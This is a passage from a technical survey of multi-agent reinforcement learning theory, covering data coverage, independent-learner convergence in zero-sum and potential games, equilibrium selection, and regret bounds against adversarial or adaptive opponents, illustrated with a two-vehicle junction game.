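A large data set from two vehicles with fixed roles, where A always pushes and B always yields, contains only one joint action. It has no record of what happens when both push, so it is equally consistent with the real junction and with one where B would get a payoff of 3 at every stage by pushing. The fixed roles are not an equilibrium in that other junction. Confirming that they are an equilibrium in the real one also requires data on what happens when A alone deviates and when B alone deviates. B's deviation causes gridlock, so either the data must include gridlock or somebody must supply that knowledge separately.

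In general, the data must cover every agent's unilateral deviations from the equilibrium. Theorists measure this with a concentrability coefficient. In its basic form it is

$$C = \max_{i,\ \pi_i'}\ \max_{h,\,s,\,a}\ \frac{\text{probability of } (s,a) \text{ at stage } h \text{ under } (\pi_i', \pi_{-i}^*)}{\text{frequency of } (s,a) \text{ at stage } h \text{ in the data}},$$

where $\pi^*$ is the equilibrium. If both vehicles push at the first stage in 1% of the recorded episodes, $C$ is at least 100. If they never do, it is infinite.

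Covering unilateral deviations requires far fewer joint actions than covering all of them. When ten agents with five actions each follow a deterministic equilibrium, the equilibrium action and the deviations of single agents make up only 41 of the 9,765,625 joint actions in each state. But the data have to concentrate on those 41, which is hard to arrange before the equilibrium is known. If the agents chose their actions uniformly at random, each joint action would appear about once in ten million times, and $C$ would be at least 9,765,625.

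Wang describes an offline result by Li and colleagues for Nash equilibria in games with uncertain transition probabilities. The amount of data required grows with $\sum_i A_i$ times a coefficient of this kind. The formula has no explicit product of action counts, but the coefficient refers to joint actions and can implicitly contain one.

### Large state spaces

All the bounds that depend on $S$ assume that the agents can visit the relevant states many times. A traffic scene described by 30 yes-or-no features has about a billion possible states, and a vehicle will see most of them once or never, so it has to generalise from similar states. This is called function approximation.

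The best understood case is linear. Each agent $i$ has a list of $d$ known features $\phi_i(s,a_i)$ of the state and its own action, and approximates its action values by

$$Q_i(s,a_i) \approx \theta_i \cdot \phi_i(s,a_i),$$

averaged over what the other agents do. The agent learns the $d$ weights in $\theta_i$ instead of a value for every state, and the sample bounds depend on $d$ instead of $S$. Because the features involve only the agent's own action, the joint actions stay out of the bound as well. Wang cites a method of this type that learns Markov CCE. Gai and Shi, and Zheng and Lin, have carried linear approximation over to games with uncertain transition probabilities.

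The linear form is a strong assumption because it has to hold for the values of policies that come up during learning as well as the final ones, and those values depend on the other agents' policies. Features that describe a junction well while the other vehicle is cautious may describe it badly once that vehicle learns to drive aggressively.

These proofs don't extend to the deep neural networks that practical systems use. The assumption requires a fixed list of features, but a network learns its own. V-learning's proof also requires a separate bandit learner for each state, which changes only when play visits that state. Updating a network after one state changes the policy in many others, so the regret bound for a single state no longer applies. Replaying the training run would also be impractical, because the agents would have to store the network from every episode.

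## Games in which independent learners converge, from 2020

V-learning produces a joint policy that the agents have to replay together. In some games independent learners can do better, because the policies they actually play approach a Nash equilibrium without any shared signal. Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem shows that this can't be guaranteed in every game, so any guarantee requires payoffs with a special structure. The best-understood cases are two-player zero-sum games and games in which the agents in effect increase a common objective.

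### Fast policies and slow values

If the continuation values of a zero-sum stochastic game stood still, each state would be an ordinary matrix game, and fictitious play would find its equilibrium. But the values move while the agents learn. Sayin and co-authors dealt with this in 2020 by making the values move much more slowly than the policies. In the version that Ozdaglar and colleagues describe, each agent keeps a belief $\hat\pi(s)$ about how its opponent plays in state $s$. After seeing the opponent play $b$ there, it updates

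$$\hat\pi(s) \leftarrow \hat\pi(s) + \alpha_c\,[\,b - \hat\pi(s)\,], \qquad Q_i(s,a) \leftarrow Q_i(s,a) + \beta_c\Big[r_i(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,\hat v_i(s') - Q_i(s,a)\Big].$$

Here $b$ stands for the policy that always plays $b$, $c$ is the number of visits to $s$ so far, and $\hat v_i(s')$ is the best payoff the agent could get in $s'$ against its belief. The agent then plays a best response to its belief. Both step sizes shrink to zero, and so does the ratio $\beta_c/\alpha_c$. With $\alpha_c = c^{-0.6}$ and $\beta_c = 1/c$, for example, beliefs move about 40 times as fast as Q-values after 10,000 visits. The matrix game therefore hardly changes while the beliefs adjust.

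Each agent computes its own Q-values without knowing that the game is zero-sum, so $Q_1 + Q_2$ need not be zero during learning, and fictitious play can cycle in games that are not zero-sum. Let $m$ be the largest mismatch $|Q_1 + Q_2|$. While the Q-values stay fixed, fictitious play reduces the sum of the two agents' best-response payoffs to at most $\lambda m$, for any $\lambda$ slightly above 1. The next Q-values contain this sum multiplied by $\gamma$, so the slow updates move the mismatch towards at most $\lambda\gamma m$, which is $0.945m$ when $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\lambda = 1.05$. The mismatch therefore shrinks to zero, and from then on the values follow Shapley's contraction.

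This rule requires the agents to know the model and see each other's actions. Sayin and co-authors removed both requirements in 2021, using agents that estimate only the payoffs of their own actions. Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich (2020) separated the speeds differently, with one agent learning more slowly than the other. The fast agent stays close to a best response, so the slow one is in effect improving its worst-case payoff. They proved a finite-time bound, but the agents must agree in advance which one learns slowly.

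### Convergence of the policies in play

Ordinary gradient learning can move away from the equilibrium of a zero-sum game. Suppose one player picks a number $x$ to minimise $xy$ and the other picks $y$ to maximise it. The equilibrium is $x = y = 0$. If both players take gradient steps of size 0.1, their distance from equilibrium grows by 0.5% per step and is 145 times as large after a thousand steps. An "optimistic" gradient step adds a correction based on the latest change in the gradient (the term does not refer to exploration bonuses here). With this correction, the distance shrinks by about 0.5% per step and is less than 1% of its initial size after a thousand steps.

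In 2021, Wei, Lee, Zhang and Luo combined optimistic gradient steps with slowly changing values and proved a last-iterate bound for zero-sum stochastic games. Cai and co-authors (2023) and Chen and co-authors (2024) followed with other methods. In *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (October 2026), Zhang gives the fastest of the four rates below, for two independent learners in one uninterrupted run of play.

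| Result | Policies covered | Gap after $t$ rounds | Increase in rounds needed to halve the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei, Lee, Zhang and Luo | Final policies | $t^{-1/8}$ | 256 times |
| Chen and co-authors | Final policies, on average over runs | $t^{-1/8}$ | 256 times |
| Cai and co-authors | Policies in every round | Just slower than $t^{-1/9}$ | Over 512 times |
| Zhang | Policies in every round | $t^{-1/4}$ | 16 times |

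The gap is the sum of what the two players could gain by deviating, measured from the worst starting state. Zhang's method keeps a running average of observed payoffs and continuation values in each state, separate from the value estimates that the policies learn against. It holds those estimates fixed until play has visited every state at least once, then moves each one a small, capped distance towards the running average. A player returning to a rarely visited state therefore doesn't face a completely different matrix game each time. The policy updates also include a penalty that keeps every action's probability above zero, and the method relaxes this penalty as the estimates settle.

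In full, and without logarithms, the bound is

$$\frac{(A+B)\,(L+1)^{1/4}}{(1-\gamma)^{9/4}\,(t+1)^{1/4}},$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the players' numbers of actions and $L$ bounds the expected time to get from any state to any other. With two actions each, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $L = 9$, the formula gives about $2.6 \times 10^{12}$ rounds for a gap of 1, when total payoffs are at most 10. Average policies in one-shot games need only four times as many rounds to halve the gap, so it is expensive to insist on the policies in play. Part of that cost is unavoidable. Zhang cites a lower bound of order $t^{-1/4}$ for independent learners in one-shot games, under a mean-square version of last-iterate convergence.

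Both players must use the same rule and start from the same estimates. Because their payoffs are exact opposites, they then compute identical value estimates without communicating. Zhang reports using GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, to help with calculations in the proofs and to check them.

The assumption about $L$ matters most for safety. It must hold for every pair of stationary policies and every state, including states that everyone would like to avoid. It fails in the junction game because the vehicles can never leave Gridlock, and because they never reach it if both always yield. Making Gridlock temporary would fix only the first problem. In any game that satisfies the assumption, every bad state is certain to keep recurring whatever the agents learn, so the theorem cannot apply to a game in which agents can learn to avoid a disaster altogether.

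### Climbing a common potential

If all agents receive the same payoff, an improvement for one is an improvement for all. A Markov potential game generalises this. It has a single function $\Phi$ of the joint policy, the potential, which changes by exactly as much as an agent's own payoff whenever that agent alone changes its policy:

$$V_i^{(\pi_i',\,\pi_{-i})}(s) - V_i^{\pi}(s) \;=\; \Phi^{(\pi_i',\,\pi_{-i})}(s) - \Phi^{\pi}(s) \qquad \text{for every agent } i \text{ and state } s.$$

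When independent learners use policy gradient in a Markov potential game, the direction that raises an agent's own payoff also raises the potential $\Phi$. Together, the agents therefore perform gradient ascent on $\Phi$ without needing access to it. Leonardos and co-authors were among those who proved in 2021 that this converges to Nash equilibria.

A short argument gives the rate for exact gradients. With a small enough step size $\eta$, each joint update raises $\Phi$ by at least $\tfrac{\eta}{2}\|g\|^2$, where $\|g\|$ is the length of the gradient after the agents correct for the limits on probabilities. If $\Phi$ can rise by at most $D$ in total, at least one of the first $T$ updates has $\|g\|^2 \le 2D/(\eta T)$. A small gradient also means that no agent can gain much even from a large change of policy, because each agent faces a Markov decision process while the others stand still.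 The most that anyone can gain is at most $C\|g\|$, where $C$ is large if play seldom reaches some states. Hence some policy among the first $T$ is an equilibrium to within

$$C\sqrt{\frac{2D}{\eta T}},$$

and reaching a tolerance of $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ updates. The bound covers the best policy along the way, which need not be the last. Agents that estimate their gradients from play need more data.

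### A potential in every state is not enough

A stochastic game can lack a potential even when the payoffs in each state have one, because actions also affect transitions. Suppose two agents each pick heads or tails in a starting state, where they earn nothing. If the picks match, play moves to a state that pays 1 to agent 1. If they differ, it moves to a state that pays 1 to agent 2. Then the game ends. No action changes the current payoff in any state, so a constant is a potential for each state on its own.

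With $\gamma = 0.9$, however, the agents are in effect playing matching pennies for 0.9 in the starting state. If both start on heads, agent 2 gains 0.9 by switching, then agent 1 gains 0.9 by switching, and two more switches, each worth 0.9, bring both back to heads. A potential would have to rise by 3.6 over this cycle and still return to its starting value, which is impossible.

The junction game has the same defect, though less obviously. The single-stage payoffs in Clear have a potential, which is 0 if both vehicles yield, 1 if one pushes and 3 if both push. If both vehicles start by always yielding, A gains 10 by switching to always pushing. B then loses 6.4 by switching to pushing half the time, A gains 9.5 by going back to yielding, and B loses 5 by doing the same. Both vehicles have returned to their original policies, but the changes add up to 8.2.

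Donmez, Unlu and Sayin (2023) identify an exception in *Logit-Q Dynamics for Efficient Learning in Stochastic Teams*. If only one agent controls the transitions, the others cannot affect their own continuation values, so only current payoffs matter to them. The game then keeps its potential structure if the controlling agent's payoff is a potential for the payoffs in each state.

### Zero-sum games on a network

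Results for zero-sum games usually hold only for two players, but networked zero-sum games are a larger class that retains much of the same structure. In these games, each agent's payoff is a sum of terms, each depending on its own action and one neighbour's, and all the agents' payoffs add up to zero. If each agent randomises independently using its own marginal distribution from a coarse correlated equilibrium, the result is a Nash equilibrium, so the agents don't need a shared signal. Researchers call this equilibrium collapse.

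The proof for a one-shot game is short. Let $P$ be a CCE and let $x_i$ be agent $i$'s own action frequencies under $P$. An agent that deviates to action $a_i$ meets its neighbours one at a time in the payoff formula, so correlation between the neighbours makes no difference, and it earns $u_i(a_i, x_{-i})$. By the definition of a CCE this is no more than $u_i(P)$. Adding up over the agents gives

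$$\sum_i \max_{a_i} u_i(a_i, x_{-i}) \;\le\; \sum_i u_i(P) \;=\; 0 \;=\; \sum_i u_i(x).$$

No agent's best payoff can be below what it earns under $x$, so by the inequality the two must be equal for every agent, and no agent gains by deviating. If $P$ is only an $\varepsilon$-CCE, each of the $n$ agents can gain at most $n\varepsilon$ by deviating. The junction game lacks this property, as the vehicles' separate coin tosses showed.

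In a game with a fixed number of stages, the same argument applies backwards from the last stage, provided the transitions also decompose across the network. This requires each agent whose actions affect the next state to be a neighbour of every other agent, and the transition probabilities to be a weighted mixture of these agents' separate effects.

Ma (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games*, proves a last-iterate result for this class. All agents update their policies together, using optimistic steps and a bonus of size $\tau$ for random behaviour. After $t$ updates, the most that any agent can gain is at most

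$$C\,(t+H+2)^{2H}(1-\eta\tau)^{t/2} + \tau H \log A,$$

where $H$ is the number of stages, $A$ the largest number of actions and $\eta$ the step size. The first term eventually vanishes exponentially fast. The second is the distortion that the bonus causes, so a smaller bonus gives a more accurate result but slower learning. With the best choice of $\tau$, it takes about $n^2H^3\log A/\varepsilon$ updates to reach a tolerance of $\varepsilon$, leaving out logarithmic factors.

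Halving the tolerance doubles the work for Ma's method, while in Zhang's result it multiplies the work by 16, but Ma's agents have far more information. They know the payoffs and transition probabilities and see each other's complete policies before every update. Ma's method therefore computes an equilibrium by gradual adjustment, and Ma leaves learning from sampled play as an open problem. In tests on ten random games with three players, two states and five stages, the method ended about as close to equilibrium as one that solves the stages one by one. The runs with the smallest bonus took 20 million updates.

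### One rule for rivals and teammates

An independent learner may not know whether it is facing a rival or a teammate. *Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games* gives a rule that works for both two-player zero-sum games and teams of any size. Each agent quickly estimates the payoffs of its own actions, shifts its policy more slowly towards the action that looks best, and updates its state values most slowly. Zhang's method has the same order of speeds.

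For teams, the proof shows that the common value estimates eventually almost stop falling, because a shift towards a better response raises the common payoff, apart from estimation errors that fade. Since the estimates are also bounded, they converge. The proof cannot use a contraction because different equilibria can have different values.

The agents never stop exploring, so they reach only an approximate equilibrium. The guaranteed tolerance is the exploration rate times $2/(1-\gamma)^2$ times the largest payoff. With 1% exploration, $\gamma = 0.9$ and payoffs of at most 1, the tolerance is 2, and the total discounted payoff can be at most 10. A tolerance of 0.1 would require an exploration rate of 0.05%.

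There is no bound on how long convergence takes, and for teams the step-size conditions suggest that it could take very long. Under these conditions, the policy steps after $k$ stages are less than $k^{0.1}$ times as large as the value steps. This ratio is still below 4 after a million stages and cannot reach 10 before ten billion stages. The theorems also require that every state follow every other with positive probability under every joint action, which again excludes games with avoidable disasters.

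### Which equilibrium the learners reach

Convergence doesn't ensure a good outcome, even when all agents have the same goal. Suppose two teammates each choose left or right. They earn 1 if both choose left, 2 if both choose right and 0 otherwise. Both choosing left is an equilibrium, and agents that start near it will converge to it, even if choosing right together would earn them a million instead of 2. Donmez and colleagues point out that, for this reason, teams using the earlier convergent rules can end up arbitrarily far below their best payoff.

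Their logit-Q rule uses occasional mistakes to escape. At each visit to a state, one randomly chosen agent reconsiders its action while the others repeat their last ones. It picks action $a_i$ with probability proportional to

$$\exp\!\big(Q_i(s, a_i, a_{-i})/\tau\big),$$

so it usually picks the best reply but sometimes another action. If the Q-values stood still, a team would in the long run play each joint action $a$ with probability proportional to $\exp(Q(s,a)/\tau)$, which favours the joint action with the highest common value. Since the Q-values change more and more slowly, play keeps up with them, and Donmez and colleagues prove that the team's estimated policy approaches the team optimum, up to an error that they bound.

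In the left-right game with $\tau = 0.2$, both agents choose right 99.3% of the time, and a team that starts at left needs about 300 revisions to switch to right. With $\tau = 0.05$, the team almost never makes a mistake at the better equilibrium, but it takes about a billion revisions to leave the worse one. The agents must also observe everyone's actions and keep a Q-value for each joint action, so the method again faces the curse of multiagents.

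Zhang, Shamma and Li (2024), in *Equilibrium Selection for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, prove a similar result for Markov potential games with a fixed number of stages. As mistakes become rarer, long-run play concentrates on the policies with the highest potential. When the agents are not a team, those policies may be bad for everyone. In a one-state Prisoner's Dilemma where cooperating lowers an agent's own reward by $c$ and raises only the other agent's, the potential is $-c$ times the number of cooperators, so mutual defection maximises it.

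They also adapt a rule designed to reach the highest total payoff in a broader class of games. A "content" agent almost always repeats its action, and a "discontent" one chooses at random until a good payoff makes it likely to settle. With $n$ agents, a content agent may experiment with probability at most $\epsilon^n$, where $\epsilon$ is a small error rate. For ten agents and $\epsilon = 0.1$, this means at most once in ten billion updates. The agents can also end up with a policy that some agent would want to abandon. The method computes its Q-values from known transition probabilities.

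For games with neither zero-sum nor potential structure, the policy-gradient guarantee of Giannou and colleagues is only local. In the junction game, the outcome depends on the vehicles' starting policies. Suppose the vehicles use exact gradients and very small steps. Each raises its probability of pushing when the other pushes less than 6.1% of the time and lowers it otherwise. If one starts out pushing even slightly more often, the difference grows until that vehicle always pushes and the other always yields. But if their starting policies are identical, the policies stay identical and converge to the symmetric equilibrium, in which gridlock is certain. This can happen when a designer installs the same untrained program in both vehicles. Sampling noise would usually break the tie, but the vehicles would then risk gridlock while learning which one yields.

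### Different rules and imperfect structure

Most of these theorems assume that all agents use the same rule, often with the same step sizes. *Convergence of Heterogeneous Learning Dynamics in Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (Arslantas, Yuceel and colleagues, 2023) relaxes this assumption for two-player zero-sum games. One player may know the model while the other learns from payoffs alone, one may see its opponent's actions only some of the time, and they may explore at different rates. They still converge, though only to an approximate equilibrium if they keep exploring. If their step sizes also differ, the proof requires a sufficiently small discount factor $\gamma$, which excludes far-sighted players. This is probably because different learning speeds increase the mismatch $Q_1 + Q_2$, and $\gamma$ determines how much of it carries over into the next values. The theorem also doesn't cover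 arbitrary opponents, because both players must choose from the same family of rules.

Real payoffs are rarely exactly zero-sum. If the two players' payoffs sum to at most $m$ in absolute value at every stage, an equilibrium of the nearest zero-sum game is an equilibrium of the true game to within $2m/(1-\gamma)$. But the players learn from their true payoffs, so they may not find it. In a one-shot game, the argument for fictitious play still gives a bound. The players' best-response payoffs eventually sum to at most $m$ and their actual payoffs sum to at least $-m$, so their possible gains from switching to best responses total at most $2m$. In a stochastic game, the mismatch also affects the continuation values, and the same calculation suggests that it can grow by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. Arslantas and colleagues analyse nearly zero-sum payoffs for one-shot games, but their theorem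 for stochastic games requires exactly zero-sum payoffs.

A similar result holds for games that are close to potential games. Suppose the change in $\Phi$ always matches the deviating agent's gain to within $\kappa$. If agents choose among deterministic policies and revise them one at a time, only when the gain exceeds $\kappa$, then $\Phi$ rises at every revision. The revisions must eventually stop, and at that point no agent can gain more than $\kappa$ by switching to another deterministic policy. Maheshwari and co-authors (2024) developed this idea for stochastic games and bounded how close learning comes to equilibrium.

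Such a bound is useful only if $\kappa$ is small. The gains from the four policy changes in the junction game add up to 8.2, while the changes in any potential around the same loop must add up to zero. For any choice of $\Phi$, the change in $\Phi$ therefore differs from the gain by 2 or more in at least one of the four policy changes. For comparison, two vehicles that both yield earn 20 each.

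## Opponents that do not run the learner's algorithm, from 2020

Most guarantees in the last two sections hold only if all agents follow the same learning rule, or rules from one family. A vehicle on a public road also meets others that may not follow such rules. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games*, point out that self-play does not cover opponents whose learning rules, objectives or update schedules are unknown.

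Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020) showed in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* that the self-play proof for V-learning gives no useful guarantee when the opponent can play arbitrarily. With the step sizes that work in self-play, the proof bounds the learner's total shortfall from the value of the game only by something proportional to the number of episodes. The proof relies on a symmetry that exists because one designer controls both players.

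In their setting, the learner plays $K$ episodes of $H$ stages. It sees the state and its own payoffs, but not the opponent's actions. The opponent may change its policy between episodes. The natural aim is low regret against the best fixed policy in hindsight.

### A combination lock

Tian and colleagues prove that no algorithm can achieve this aim in general without a number of episodes exponential in $H$. In the worst case the regret is at least of order

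$$\min\{\sqrt{2^H K},\; K\},$$

so it grows in proportion to $K$ until $K$ reaches about $2^H$. That is about a million episodes for 20 stages and about a trillion for 40.

The game used to prove this bound is small, with at most two states per stage, two actions for the learner and four for the opponent. It works like a combination lock. The opponent has a secret string of $H$ bits that stays the same in every episode. The two states at each stage are labelled 0 and 1, and in each episode the opponent picks at random which of them lies on the winning path. The action that keeps the learner on the path is the secret bit for that stage in state 0 and the opposite bit in state 1. One wrong action takes the learner off the path for the rest of the episode, and only episodes that end on the path give any reward.

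A policy that encodes the secret collects the payoff every time, so the best fixed policy in hindsight does very well. But the learner sees a random sequence of 0s and 1s whether it is on the path or not. It finds out only at the end whether all $H$ choices were right, and a guess succeeds with probability $2^{-H}$. The problem is as hard as finding the one good option among $2^H$ by trying them. The bound also covers learners with history-dependent policies, so remembering earlier stages doesn't help.

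### What the learner gains from seeing more

Liu, Wang and Jin (2022), in *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents*, proved that the exponential bound still holds when the learner sees the opponent's actions, even in a game of constant size against an opponent with a fixed policy. The policy has to be history-dependent. The opponent's actions determine the next state, and it can choose them based on everything that has happened in the episode, so it can imitate any environment with a hidden state. Some of these environments take exponentially many episodes to learn. A similar bound holds if the opponent draws one of $H$ Markov policies at random before each episode, because the draw then acts as the hidden state.

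Low regret becomes possible if the opponent reveals its whole policy after every episode. Liu, Wang and Jin give an algorithm whose regret against the best Markov policy is of order $\sqrt{H^4S^2AK}$, where $S$ is the number of states and $A$ here counts joint actions. Against the best history-dependent policy, they need the opponent to use few different policies. A one-state example shows why. Both players have two actions, and the learner earns 1 if it matches the opponent's action at the last stage. In each episode the opponent draws its whole sequence of actions at random, so no learner can expect more than $1/2$ per episode. But in hindsight, the opponent's earlier actions identify the episode, so a policy that memorises all the sequences can predict nearly every last action, provided $K$ is well below $2^H$. The resulting regret is exponential in $H$, mainly because the benchmark is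 unreasonable.

Computation is a separate obstacle. In *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play*, Bai, Jin and Yu (2020) proved that learning a best response to a fixed but unknown opponent is as hard as learning parity with noise. In that problem, the learner must recover a secret subset of positions in a bit string. Each example shows random bits and whether the secret positions contain an odd number of ones, but some of the answers are wrong. Nobody knows a fast way to recover the subset. The same paper gives an efficient algorithm for learning an equilibrium of a zero-sum game, so in the worst case exploiting one particular opponent is harder than finding a policy that is safe against all of them.

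Liu, Wang and Jin extended the computational result to show that learning is hard even when the learner knows the game and the opponent picks from a short, known list of Markov policies and reveals its choice after each episode. No polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee low regret in this setting unless randomised algorithms can solve all problems in NP efficiently, which few computer scientists believe. The difficulty arises because the learner has to find one policy that does well on average against several opponents, and this task can encode a hard logic puzzle.

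All these constructions give the opponent a great deal of control over the transitions. Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour (2026), in *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses*, study environments where an adversary controls them only at $\Lambda$ fixed stages of the episode, for instance where network traffic passes through a vulnerable router. Their regret bound is of order

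$$H S^{\Lambda}\sqrt{K S A^{\Lambda+1}},$$

where $A$ now counts only the learner's actions. The bound is exponential in $\Lambda$ rather than in $H$. With two actions and three hostile stages out of 20, the factor $A^{\Lambda+1}$ is 16, compared with about a million if every transition is hostile. The algorithm has to know which stages are hostile, and without that knowledge the regret grows like $K^{2/3}$. This doesn't help at the junction, where the other vehicle can contribute to gridlock at any stage.

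### Settling for the value of the game

Tian and colleagues responded to their lower bound by weakening the standard. Nash-value regret compares the learner's payoff with the minimax value $V^*$, the amount the learner could guarantee if it knew the game:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(V^*(s_1^k) - V^{(\mu^k,\nu^k)}(s_1^k)\Big).$$

Here $\mu^k$ and $\nu^k$ are the players' policies in episode $k$, and $s_1^k$ is the starting state. The combination lock does not make this standard hard to meet. If an opponent changed the secret in every episode, no policy could do better than guessing, so the value of the lock is close to zero, and a learner that earns nothing has almost no Nash-value regret.

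To meet the new standard, Tian and colleagues made V-learning forget faster. They replaced the step size $(H+1)/(H+t)$ with $(GH+1)/(GH+t)$, where a larger $G$ gives more weight to recent visits. Leaving out logarithms and a term that does not grow with $K$, the regret is at most of order

$$\sqrt{GH^5SAK} + \frac{KH}{G}.$$

With $G=1$, as in self-play, the second term is proportional to $K$. The best choice of $G$ balances the two terms and gives $H^2(SA)^{1/3}K^{2/3}$ for large $K$. As in self-play, $A$ counts only the learner's actions. With several opponents, $V^*$ is what the learner could guarantee if they all colluded against it.

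A learner can meet the weaker standard and still do much worse than if it had repeated a single action, as an example from Liu, Wang and Jin shows. In 1,000 games of rock-paper-scissors, the opponent plays rock 500 times and then paper 500 times. A learner that picks each action a third of the time breaks even on average, so it has no Nash-value regret. Always playing paper would have won the first 500 games and tied the rest.

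At the junction, a vehicle can guarantee a discounted payoff of 10 by always yielding, and no policy guarantees more. Nash-value regret therefore compares the vehicle's payoff only with this 10. If both vehicles always yield, each earns 20 and has negative Nash-value regret, although either could have earned 30 by pushing while the other yielded. The standard limits how much others can lower the learner's payoff, but it doesn't require the learner to notice opportunities or cooperate. It also doesn't limit the loss in a single episode, since it adds up payoffs over all episodes.

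In their February 2026 paper, Liu, Luo and colleagues define a stricter version of Nash-value regret, called empirical Nash-value regret. Its benchmark is the value of a restricted game in which the opponent can choose, in each state, only among the mixtures of actions it used there. In the rock-paper-scissors example, the opponent can choose only rock or paper, so the learner can guarantee $1/3$ per game by playing paper two thirds of the time and scissors one third. The benchmark is thus about 333, between the 0 of the ordinary Nash value and the 500 of the best fixed action. If the opponent never changes its policy, the new measure equals ordinary regret.

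Their algorithm restarts its estimates when the opponent seems to have changed. Its regret is at most of order

$$\min\big\{\sqrt{K} + (CK)^{1/3},\ \sqrt{LK}\big\},$$

where $C$ measures how much the opponent's policies vary and $L$ counts how often they change. The algorithm doesn't need to know either number in advance. Over a million episodes, an opponent that changes policy ten times costs the learner about 3,200 by this formula. One that varies constantly can still cost $K^{2/3}$, or 10,000.

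### Why old estimates mislead the learner

A second 2026 paper removed the $K^{2/3}$. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games*, prove a bound of order $\sqrt{K}$ against arbitrary opponents, which is 1,000 instead of 10,000 for a million episodes. (Their introduction describes low ordinary regret as well established when the learner sees the opponent's actions. But the results it relies on concern Nash-value regret, and the 2022 lower bounds exclude the stronger claim in general.)

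They use a two-stage game to explain the difficulty. The learner reaches the same second-stage state in every episode and has only one action there. The opponent makes the learner's loss in this state 0 for the first 990,000 of a million episodes and 1 for the last 10,000.

The learner estimates the cost by averaging over all its visits. After $j$ bad episodes the average is $j/(990{,}000+j)$, which never exceeds 0.01. Over the last 10,000 episodes, the estimated costs passed to the first stage therefore add up to at most 100, while the true cost is 10,000. In a game where the learner could have avoided the state, it would have had almost no reason to, even though it updated the estimate after every visit.

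Forgetting faster lets the estimate adapt sooner, but leaves fewer observations to average out noise. If the learner starts afresh after about $W$ visits, slow adaptation adds about $W$ to the regret and repeated relearning adds about $K/\sqrt{W}$. For a million episodes the best compromise is $W = 10{,}000$, where each adds about 10,000. Liu, Luo and colleagues use this argument to prove that V-learning with periodic restarts at a fixed rate cannot achieve worst-case regret below order $K^{2/3}$, even when the opponent changes its policy at most once. The February algorithm handles such an opponent because it adapts its restarts, but nobody has shown that adaptive restarts achieve $\sqrt{K}$ regret against opponents that keep changing.

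The new algorithm maintains a huge collection of candidate tables instead of a single running average per state. Each table predicts the future loss from every state and comes with its own policy. After each episode, the algorithm shifts weight away from candidates whose predictions at one stage were too low, given the loss that followed and their own predictions for the next stage. It then mixes the candidates' policies separately in every state, with weights that limit the gap between predicted and actual losses, whatever the opponent does next. Its regret is of order $H^{3/2}S\sqrt{AK}$, where $S$ now counts the states across all stages.

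This bound has a better rate but larger constants. Take ten stages with 100 states each and five actions for the learner, so that an episode pays at most 10. Without constants and logarithms, the two formulas give the following numbers of episodes:

| Average shortfall per episode | Tian and colleagues | The $\sqrt{K}$ algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5\times10^{8}$ | $5\times10^{9}$ |
| 0.1 | $5\times10^{11}$ | $5\times10^{11}$ |
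| 0.01 | $5\times10^{14}$ | $5\times10^{13}$ |

The $\sqrt{K}$ algorithm also needs exponential time and memory, because the number of candidate tables can reach $(HK+1)^S$. For a two-stage game with ten states and a million episodes, that limit is about $10^{63}$. Tian and colleagues' algorithm, by contrast, stores only one number per state and action at each stage. The $\sqrt{K}$ result is therefore mainly of theoretical interest, because it shows that the learner gets enough data to achieve a rate of $\sqrt{K}$. Whether an efficient algorithm can do so is an open problem. Liu, Luo and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-6 materially influenced the algorithm and parts of the proofs.

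In symmetric zero-sum games, the learner can protect the value much more easily. Ablin and Cohen (2025), in *Playing Markov Games Without Observing Payoffs*, consider games where swapping the two players' actions in any state reverses the sign of the payoff, so the value is zero. Their learner sees the opponent's actions but never its own payoffs, and it doesn't know the transition probabilities. It imitates the opponent so that, in each state, the action pair $(a, b)$ occurs about as often as $(b, a)$. The payoffs of the two pairs cancel, however play moves between states. With $n$ actions, the total payoff over $T$ episodes is within $O(n\sqrt{TSH})$ of zero, and the algorithm runs in polynomial time. But the guarantee limits gains as well as losses, so the learner only draws even against a weak opponent.

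### Opponents that respond to the learner

All these measures of regret compare the learner with an alternative while holding the opponent's recorded policies fixed, but a real opponent might have changed its later policies in response to the alternative. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players who use tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last action, each earn 0.6 per round. Against a fixed record of cooperation, defecting would have earned more in every round, so both have high ordinary regret. Two players who minimise that regret end up defecting and earn 0.2.

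The junction has the same problem when the vehicles yield under a threat. If each stage counts as its own episode, the other vehicle yielded every time in the record, and always pushing against this record would have earned 3 per stage instead of 2. But a push would have triggered the punishment, and the vehicle that pushed would have earned 1.2 per stage on the discounted scale.

Policy regret corrects this by comparing what the learner earned with what it would have earned if the opponent had reacted to the alternative. No learner can keep policy regret low against every opponent. For example, if an opponent cooperates forever after one first move and never after the other, a learner that picks the wrong move cannot recover. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues therefore require players to behave similarly after similar histories. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) extends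 policy regret to stochastic games and achieves regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ episodes if the opponent's responses satisfy a consistency condition. Some steps of its algorithms are computationally inefficient, and it is not known whether efficient versions exist.

### Attackers trained against a fixed policy

The regret bounds apply to a learner that keeps learning. Developers often freeze a policy before they deploy it, and an attacker can then practise against a copy indefinitely. The attacker faces a single-agent problem, as the challengers did in Littman's soccer test.

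Gleave and co-authors applied the idea in 2020 to simulated robots that other researchers had trained by self-play in two-player contests. They froze these agents and trained new opponents against them, using less than 3% as much training as the agents had received. In one contest, a runner tries to get past a blocker. The new blocker won 86% of the episodes without standing up, while the normal blocker won 47%. Its unusual movements caused the runner to stumble. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner did much better against the new blocker but worse against normal blockers.

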